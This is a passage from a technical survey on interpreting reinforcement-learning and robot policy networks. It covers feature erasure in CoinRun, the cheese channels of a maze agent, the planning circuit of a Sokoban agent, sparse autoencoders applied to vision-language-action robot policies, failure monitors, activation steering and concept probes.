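To test the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive a chosen feature. For a direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's filters by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. The directions nearly coincided with single channels, so the edit came close to disconnecting one channel. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause:

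| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature erased | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature erased | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Erasing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other failures almost unchanged. This is far better evidence for the label than a set of matching pictures. The second edit was less precise, because failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97. This may be because enemies can turn round.

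The last row gives the failure rate of an agent that can't see buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while erasing the feature raised it by 12.4, or 39 per cent as much. The edited agent must still have been detecting many buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised that 39 per cent to about 50 per cent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network has no connections that skip a layer, so whatever else it uses to detect buzzsaws must also pass through the edited layer, in directions that nobody had labelled "buzzsaw".

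### Do varied levels produce readable features?

The researchers noticed that the readable layer worked at the level of objects, and that CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The game's small visual patterns hardly vary, and the features in lower layers looked like memorised colour combinations. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features at one level of description, such as objects, if its training data varies enough at that level, and usually doesn't otherwise. They reasoned that an agent trained on the same few game levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a coin detector that works everywhere.

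They trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two of the researchers then independently judged eight features of each agent, without being told the number of levels. These are averages, with the lowest and highest of the four ratings in the last column:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
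| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels. Their features became readable over roughly the same range in which the agents learned to handle new levels.

The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and list several flaws in this test. The raters could partly guess the number of levels, because an agent that has memorised its levels produces a smoother value curve. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The judgements were subjective. For one agent with 100 levels, one rater found 53 per cent of the features readable and the other found 9 per cent. Raters also marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects. An agent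 that has memorised its levels is likely to give weight to such objects, so the ratings partly measured memorisation, and some of the match between the two columns was built in.

Later evidence is indirect. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks on CoinRun to predict the reward from two successive images. The better of the two main networks had an average squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean. When Filan edited the images so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it, this network predicted an average reward of 0.3 instead of 10. For pairs of images made of random pixels, it predicted 40 or more. Training simple models to read the distance between agent and coin from the activations did not reveal an accurate representation of that distance.

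These networks trained on nearly 10,000 episodes of a randomly generated game without learning a feature that most people would consider essential to the task. This counts against a simple reading of the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Filan's networks predicted rewards and never chose actions, and the coin always sits in a similar place at the end of a level, so the data lacked the kind of variation that the edited images tested. The 2020 study had already stated that a feature must be relevant to the task, and a network can predict this reward without measuring any distance. A direct test would vary the number of levels for agents in several games and have outsiders rate the features.

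### Grouping whole scenes

Researchers can also use features to sort entire observations. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, asked whether agents group scenes by what is happening in them. They used Procgen, a collection of randomly generated games that includes CoinRun. Atari games are less suitable because scenes with the same meaning usually have nearly the same pixels.

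Their agent contains an extra module that squeezes the features of each observation down to a point on a plane. To keep similar observations together, training minimises

$$-\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the similarity of observations $i$ and $j$ in the original features and $q_{ij}$ is their similarity on the plane. The module also places eight reference points on the plane and gives each observation the number of the nearest one. That number goes back into the policy, so this is a part of the agent and not a post hoc analysis. The agent's scores stayed close to those of an ordinary PPO agent.

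In the platform game Ninja, the eight groups corresponded to phases of play such as "walks on the ledge and prepares to jump to a higher ledge". Fifteen people each watched clips from two games, sorted by group. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were between 4.10 and 4.50 for statements that the clips in a group showed the same skill, matched its description and helped them understand the agent. Ratings of randomly sorted clips would be needed to tell how much of this agreement is due to the grouping.

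Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents naturally organise scenes by meaning. Their evidence that this happens naturally is thin, because training the module pulls the groups closer together. When they plotted an ordinary PPO agent's features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method, they saw no clear groups.

The groups did reveal one probable mistake by the agent. In Ninja, the player earns points by touching a mushroom at the right-hand end. Observations entered the group that seemed to represent approaching the mushroom when the wall at that end came into view. In one episode where the wall was visible without the mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. It had apparently learned to respond to the wall, which always accompanies the mushroom, much as the Pong agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle.

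### Cheese in a maze

Researchers ran a more thorough experiment on a network that made a similar error. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese within the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A formula based on three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when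 the cheese was near.

They then examined a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, about halfway through the network. By eye, they found 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese when they moved it around the maze.

#### Swapping the channels

If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a completely different maze should not change the agent's behavior, provided that the cheese is in the same place. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were at that location in its own maze.

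Mini and colleagues tried both swaps in 200 mazes. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11 per cent when they matched. The difference is good evidence that the channels affect the action through the cheese's position. The changes when the positions matched mean that the channels also carry other information about the maze.

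Another control used 11 other channels chosen at random. This time the researchers measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes, which is much smaller because most squares offer no real choice. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88 per cent with matching cheese positions and 1.26 per cent with random ones, while for the other channels it was 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Only the cheese channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but the effect was modest, and the researchers say it was weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

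#### Moving the cheese inside the network

The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation.

To measure this, they used the probability of taking the direct path to a target, adjusted for length. For a path of $t$ steps with actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$, the score is

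$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

For two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This is a typical probability per step; the chance of reaching the target is much lower on a long path. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

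Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-tracking circuits outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but some of the shortfall may come from the crudeness of the edits. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity in each channel, which the edits imitate with one large number.

They also recorded how the activations change when cheese is added to a maze, and subtracted that difference while the agent was playing. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few mazes it did not. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. When they did the same for the top-right corner, adding the difference drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The labels "cheese" and "corner" alone give no reason to expect this asymmetry.

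### A plan stored in channels

The most complete account of such a network is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable and the player has to think ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, with no built-in search or model of the game.

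The input image measures 10 by 10 pixels, one for each square of the board. A brown pixel is a box, a red one a target and a green one the player, so the network receives something close to a list of object positions. The study explains how the network gets from those positions to a plan, but reveals little about how a network could recognise a box in an ordinary picture.

The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. It runs through them three times before every action, and each channel keeps a grid that matches the board. After inspecting all 96 channels, the researchers sorted them into groups. They then tested several groups by editing activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

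| What the channels mark | Number | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 20 | 86.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move from a square | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | not listed |
| Next action, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 | not listed |
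| No label found | 21 | not listed |

The near-perfect scores are for channels just before the output, where high scores are expected. The box channels are more interesting because they represent moves that may be many steps ahead. The score for the player's own moves is lower partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous time step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To control for the different number of channels in each group, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent.

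#### How the plan grows

Because the plan is visible in the channels, the researchers could look up the weights between them and work out what each step does.

1. Filters that respond to the colours of boxes and targets activate the first few squares of a path, forwards from each box and backwards from each target.
2. Other filters extend the path. If "right" is active on one square, they activate "right" on the next. Weaker weights allow a turn, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.
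3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters pass these values back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another route develop.
4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In one level, the network backed out of a path that ran into a wall. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall. In another level, with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

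The researchers also used this account to predict how to make the network work on larger boards. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and its long paths faded on much larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 kept the paths stable, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. For this test, the researchers replaced the final layers, which only fit the small board, with a separately trained readout. They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

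This fully qualifies as a circuit because it has named parts, known connections and tests of how the parts work together. It is still unfinished because 21 channels have no label, and the existing labels are approximate. Reconstructions of each channel from the visible objects and the future moves correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for the combined channels, compared with 0.40 for the unlabeled channels.

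### Filters read from the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret weights because they already knew what the channels on both sides meant. In an ordinary network, weights are hard to read on their own, since a nonlinear step after each layer sets negative values to zero and the effect of one weight depends on all the others. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replace this step with a multiplication. Each layer applies two sets of filters, $U$ and $V$, to its input $x$ and multiplies the results at every position:

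$$(x * U)\odot(x * V)$$

The output now contains only products of pairs of inputs, and standard algebra can rewrite any such expression as a sum of squares. For a chosen output direction,

$$Q(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each $f_i$ is a filter, called an eigenfilter, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the size and sign of its contribution. Finding the eigenfilters doesn't require running the network on any data. In the smallest case, $U$ picks out the input $x_1$ and $V$ picks out $x_2$, so the output is $x_1x_2$. This equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, which gives one filter with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue.

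Oozeer and colleagues trained agents of this kind on four Procgen games, and the agents performed about as well as a comparable standard network. They then looked for a representation of the cheese in a maze agent. The weights alone were not enough to identify which output direction to decompose, so the researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. They trained it to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese, and used the probe's main component as the direction.

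The strongest positive filter for that direction was most active at the cheese but also responded to other parts of the maze. The strongest negative filter counteracted those other responses without cancelling the one at the cheese, so together they formed a cheese detector. But the main component accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 components to reach 90 per cent, so this detector is one part of a larger mechanism.

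The team also checked how many filters the agent needs. Keeping two per output channel restored its full performance because, as in the small example, a product of two filters always breaks down into at most two squares, so keeping both removes nothing. This result is therefore not evidence of simplicity. The result for the last hidden layer is more informative, because that layer has many relevant filters for each action, and the agent still solved nearly all mazes with only the strongest one per action.

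The method's main limitation is that it works only for agents built this way from the start. But it gives exact expressions for each layer, whereas most accounts of features depend on which observations the researchers collected.

### Features that exist more than once

In CoinRun, the maze and Sokoban, removing or editing the labelled features left part of the agents' behaviour unexplained. One likely reason is that the networks represent the same thing in several places. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that represented a single piece of cheese and suspected there were more.

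Experiments on individual channels can be misleading when channels are redundant. Suppose two channels both detect buzzsaws, and the agent jumps if either is active. Erasing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. Artificially activating one makes the agent jump, so that channel looks like the only buzzsaw detector. Erasing a channel tests whether the agent needs it while everything else is working, and activating it tests whether it is enough to cause the action, but neither experiment can show that a list of features is complete.

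Interventions on the game help here because they measure the total effect, which can then be compared with the effect of a single feature. Making the buzzsaws invisible showed how badly an agent would play with no information about them, and the labelled feature accounted for less than half of that effect. Without this comparison, a rise in failures from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent would have looked like nearly complete success.

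There is no such total for Sokoban. After the stored contents of all 59 path channels were erased, the network still solved about 42 per cent as many levels as before. This is partly because it could rebuild some of the plan from the current image at every step, and the 21 unlabelled channels may also have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

This limits what a labelled feature can be used for. It can support the claim that an agent reacts to buzzsaws through a certain channel, and researchers can use that channel to change the agent's behaviour. But removing the channel doesn't establish that the agent can no longer detect buzzsaws, which someone would want to know before relying on the edited network.

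## Sparse features in policies that control robots from camera images

Researchers labelled the channels of game-playing networks largely by hand, and some of what those networks used remained unlabelled. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained without labels, is meant to find a network's features automatically. In 2026 several groups applied sparse autoencoders to policies that control robots from camera images.

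### More quantities than coordinates

A layer outputs a fixed number of values, or coordinates, but a network may need to track many more quantities than that. It can represent them all by giving each quantity a direction that combines several coordinates. This is called superposition, and it works as long as only a few of the quantities are present at once. Anyone reading the network then finds parts of many quantities mixed together in each coordinate, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*.

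Suppose a layer has two coordinates and represents three facts about a robot. "Near the bowl" has the direction (1, 0), "gripper closed" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "arm moving down" has (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −1 could then mean that the gripper is closed or that the arm is moving down.

A sparse autoencoder separates the facts in two steps. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form:

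$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary. In the example, let the encoder's weights also be the three directions, with all biases at zero:

| Facts present | Activation | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
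| Near the bowl | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gripper closed | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Arm moving down | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| Near the bowl and gripper closed | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

Two mixed coordinates have become three separate features. When two facts occur together, the code still identifies both, but at half their strength.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code:

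$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The penalty is necessary because different codes can reconstruct the same activation. Both (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) rebuild the activation (2, 0) exactly, but (3, 1, 1) has three nonzero entries although only one fact is present. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1). Many recent autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest numbers in the code.

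Olson and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a network that processes photographs. They counted features whose responses covered at least 99 per cent of some category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, in a standard hierarchy of objects. Of the dictionaries' 491,520 features, only 479 met this standard, about one in a thousand, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

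A vision-language-action policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further to imitate recorded demonstrations.

Two such policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the studies. Both are trained by imitation. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and represents each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has a vision-language "backbone" and a smaller "action expert" that produces a short sequence of continuous movements. Researchers mostly test them in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten household tasks each.

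The results apply only partly to reinforcement-learning agents, because these policies learned to imitate a demonstrator's actions rather than to maximise reward. There is therefore no reason to expect their features to track future reward. The studies are better evidence about the method, particularly whether it finds features that people can name and that affect behaviour.

### Features that change at key moments

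A dictionary may hold thousands of features, and testing one means running the robot many times. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, choose the candidates from the robot's behaviour:

1. They reduce the path of the robot's hand to a few points that straight lines can connect without straying far from it. These points often fall on moments such as a grasp or a release.
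2. They group similar moments within a task by camera image, robot position and progress.
3. They score each feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls at those moments.

Since the moments come from the hand's path alone, the features have no say in which events count.

To test a feature, they set its number in the code to zero and add only the resulting change to the original activation. This leaves intact whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. For comparison, they tested features with high average activity near the events, features with high average activity throughout the task, and randomly chosen ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after zeroing one feature, averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5:

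| Part and layer | No edit | Changes at events | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by the event score mattered far more than features chosen by activity, which supports the score. In the π0.5 backbone, no single feature made much difference, perhaps because others carried the same information. In the action expert, almost any strongly active feature was indispensable, so the result there reveals little about particular events. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, zeroing a feature chosen for one task hurt other tasks about as much, so a label like "grasping the bowl" would be too narrow for many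 of these features.

OpenVLA's dictionary has 32,768 features for 4,096 coordinates, but those for π0.5 have only as many features as coordinates (2,048 in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert). The π0.5 dictionaries therefore can't give every quantity its own direction if the layer is in superposition, meaning that it represents more quantities than it has coordinates.

Success rates also don't capture changes in how the robot moves. When Jin and colleagues multiplied a feature in the action expert by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on one task, and another feature added 7.2 cm on a second task. Every attempt still succeeded. But the feature behind the 6.1 cm increase came from the random sample, not the ranking. On a real arm, suppressing features at layer 17 left the hand farther from the red or yellow chips it was told to approach. The researchers kept these edits small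 because stronger ones could cause dangerous movements.

### What the reconstruction loses

An explanation built from an autoencoder's features leaves out any part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Jin and colleagues tested whether this part matters by replacing a layer's activation with its reconstruction and changing nothing else. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, but success fell from 68 per cent to zero. At layer 31, it captured 99.5 per cent, and success fell to 34.8 per cent. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of attempts at every layer they tried. They think a small error can change one of OpenVLA's tokens, and that such errors build up until the robot stalls.

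Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that π0.5 can fail this way too. They trained more than 520 autoencoders, each with four or eight times as many features as the activations have coordinates, on five policies tuned on demonstrations. When they averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action positions before encoding them, success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the reconstruction captured over 95 per cent of the variance. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Explained variance is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction preserves what the policy needs, because a policy may depend on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

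Better measures are hard to find. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, a suite used to compare autoencoders for language models. Two gave lower scores as training went on, so an untrained autoencoder would score higher than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably tell the designs apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The audit doesn't cover robot policies, but it found reconstruction error to be the steadiest measure, and reconstruction error did not predict OpenVLA's collapse.

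### Names that hold on new recordings

Researchers usually name these features from the inputs that activate them most strongly, as they did with the channels of game-playing networks. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues named features of OpenVLA and π0.5 by inspecting episodes, and classed most as memorised, meaning that they responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were.

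Ahmed and colleagues blame the procedure, which averaged all the tokens of a frame and never tested a name on other episodes. Their method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts that the simulator can label, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". MIND names a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires on at least 5 per cent of the concept's occurrences. Both conditions must also hold on episodes not used to choose the name.

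For OpenVLA, the autoencoder had 16,384 features at layer 20, and their names were tested on a task it had not been trained on. Some names for movements and robot states passed, while raw coordinates, random directions and an untrained copy of the policy produced no names that passed. For π0.5, with four times as many features as coordinates at layers 7, 11 and 15, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates. Because the floor is only 5 per cent, a feature named "gripper closing next" could pass while missing 19 closings out of 20, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the gripper will stay open.

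They then fixed one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Control features raised it by no more than 0.08. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Activating the feature for movement in the +x direction lowered the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature's name correctly describes when it is active, but using the name to predict the effect of activating it would give the wrong direction.

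A feature's name can also pass every test on new recordings and still be wrong if two things always appear together in those recordings. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location appear together in this way. A feature named for a can of soup might respond to the place where the soup normally stands. They cite a benchmark in which slightly moving the objects cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 38 per cent at best. Ahmed and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by shifting objects up to 13 cm in their simulated tests of π0.5.

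Grant and colleagues also tried to show that π0.5 replays movements to fixed positions. They recorded its activations during one task and copied them into the policy during another. π0.5 repeated the recorded movements in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. But they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, where the policy has nearly finished computing the movement, so a replay is to be expected whatever the earlier layers represent.

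### Features that warn of failure

Features that track what a policy is doing might also show when it is about to fail. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten long tasks, about half of them successful. They averaged the activations of layer 0 over the image, used an autoencoder to encode them into 2,048 features, and trained a simple model to predict failure from those features. The AUROC, which is the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, was 0.81 with the features and 0.80 with the raw activations, so the autoencoder had kept most of the relevant information.

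A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states, ran the policy several times from each, and marked the point after which almost no run succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.71 with the features and 0.65 with the raw activations, with widely overlapping margins of error. At one setting, the alarm caught 55 per cent of failures in time but also went off in 25 per cent of successful attempts.

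Some individual features were strongly associated with the outcome. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, typically with the arm almost motionless beside the object. The researchers call such features markers of an outcome, not causes, and they did not edit any. Differences between tasks could account for part of the association. For three of the five features most closely linked to failure, the 30 attempts in which the feature was most active all came from the moka-pot task. OpenVLA failed that task 88 per cent of the time, so a feature that simply responded to moka pots would also be associated with failure. This objection applies less to feature 480, because the attempts in which it was most active span four tasks.

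Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happened when a feature became active, and a second model used the description to predict the feature's activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 with descriptions of other features. Description quality varied, and for feature 850, its own description scored 0.42 while another feature's scored 0.95.

Ahmed and colleagues built a failure monitor that uses only named features. On π0.5 in simulation, it scored 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that uses the full activation, and it gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts, against 6 per cent for the other monitor. It typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, so it detects failures more than it predicts them. On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance.

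The named monitor's main advantage is that it can report which features set off the alarm. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, it reports that the policy chose to close the gripper too early. These reports correctly categorized only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Clamping had shown that some of these features affect the arm's movement, but the researchers did not test whether changing them would have prevented a failure.

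### Steering drones and walking routes

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, come closer to the agents in the rest of this field, because their policy learned by reinforcement. It flies eight small drones to their goals, but it receives positions, speeds and distances to obstacles instead of images. The autoencoder reads a layer of 30 numbers where these inputs come together. Das and colleagues selected features that correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change and trained a second policy to adjust them at every step:

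$$z'_j = m_j z_j + c_j$$

When the drones had to fly in a square, the average error in their spacing fell from 0.280 to 0.086, and 98.5 per cent of flights had no collisions. Inserting the unedited reconstruction left the error at 0.284, so the improvement came from the edits. Adjusting all 30 numbers directly, without an autoencoder, raised the error to 0.797. The features were evidently convenient controls, but this doesn't show what they mean. In another test, the drones learned to avoid surveillance cameras using information that the second policy had and the original policy lacked.

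Policies can also be steered without an autoencoder. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied policies that follow written directions through buildings using camera images, and that usually learn by imitating example routes. One of them, AwareVLN, sometimes reasons in words before it moves, but with an unfamiliar fisheye camera it did so in only 3 per cent of decisions, down from 12 per cent. The researchers took its average activation when reasoning, subtracted its average when acting directly, and added the difference at one layer. At full strength, this made the policy reason every time, while adding random directions had no such effect.

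In real buildings, success rose from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent with steering. This comparison is biased towards steering, because an operator switched it on only after the unmodified policy had failed. The higher figure therefore includes both the original successes and those from a second chance, and no control group got a second chance without steering.

Ahmed and colleagues also fitted a direction to labelled examples in OpenVLA. It moved the arm the intended way in 95 to 100 per cent of steps, about as often as the best features did. The benefit of a dictionary of features is that researchers can fit it before deciding which concepts to look for.

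### Little work on game-playing agents

No published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that learned Atari or Procgen games from pixels. The nearest result concerns networks that are sparse without one. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights. Of the 64 units in the next layer, only 1 to 3 were active in a version of Pong without randomness, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. In agents with ordinary trainable filters, 55 to 64 units were active under matched conditions. Units are not necessarily easy to interpret just because few are active. If three units carry everything the agent needs for Pong, at least one of them probably mixes several quantities.

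In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that first learned to imitate a script and was then trained by reinforcement. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule, but it receives the board as symbols, not images. The features selected for each bucket were active in every decision that used that bucket. As a group, though, they matched the chosen bucket only 51 per cent of the time they fired. The match is also partly a result of the autoencoder's training, which required the features to predict the agent's action scores, and the bucket is part of the action. Tan and colleagues report no edits to the features.

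CoinRun would be a good place to start with agents that act on pixels. Researchers already know how often its agent fails when buzzsaws are invisible, so they could erase every feature that a dictionary links to buzzsaws and see how closely the agent's failure rate matches.

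## Matching human concepts and words to a trained agent

Researchers who inspect channels or train sparse autoencoders first find features in the network, then name them. Researchers can also start with a concept that people already use and check whether a trained agent represents it and acts on it.

### What counts as a concept

A property or relation counts as a concept here if people agree on when it applies, someone can check it in the image or the game state, and it can be part of a reason for acting.

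The concept "ball" in Pong is easy to agree on and to check, since anyone can point to the ball in a frame and a program can read its coordinates from the game's memory. But the presence of a ball is not a reason to move up rather than down. The relation "the ball is above the paddle" is, and it is just as easy to check.

"Danger" is a reason for acting, but people disagree about borderline cases and no byte in the game's memory records it. A researcher has to replace it with a rule, such as "a ghost is within three squares of Ms. Pac-Man", and add an exception for when she has eaten a power pellet and can eat the ghosts. The rule "the agent will lose a life within 20 steps" is also easy to check, but whether it holds for a given frame depends on the agent's skill as well as the game.

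"Aiming" is even harder to label. Two people can watch the same return and disagree about whether the agent aimed it, and they can't settle this from the frame because aiming is a claim about how the agent would play in other situations. "Aiming" therefore can't serve as a label for single frames, though it can be the conclusion of an explanation. To test it, someone would have to move the opponent and see whether the agent sends the ball elsewhere.

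In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) use different criteria for a concept. It has to draw on people's knowledge of the domain, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" is a concept, but "knight in A4" is not, because it has no stated bearing on winning. Players can disagree about whether a king is safe, so a researcher who needs labelled examples still has to turn "king safety" into a rule.

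### From labelled frames to a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They collect frames in which the concept holds and frames in which it doesn't. For Atari games, a program can label the frames from the console's memory, as Anand and colleagues did.
2. They run the network on every frame and record the activations $h$ of one layer.
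3. They fit weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ is close to 1 when the concept holds and close to 0 when it doesn't. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on new frames and compare it with a control, such as a probe for random labels or a probe of an untrained network.

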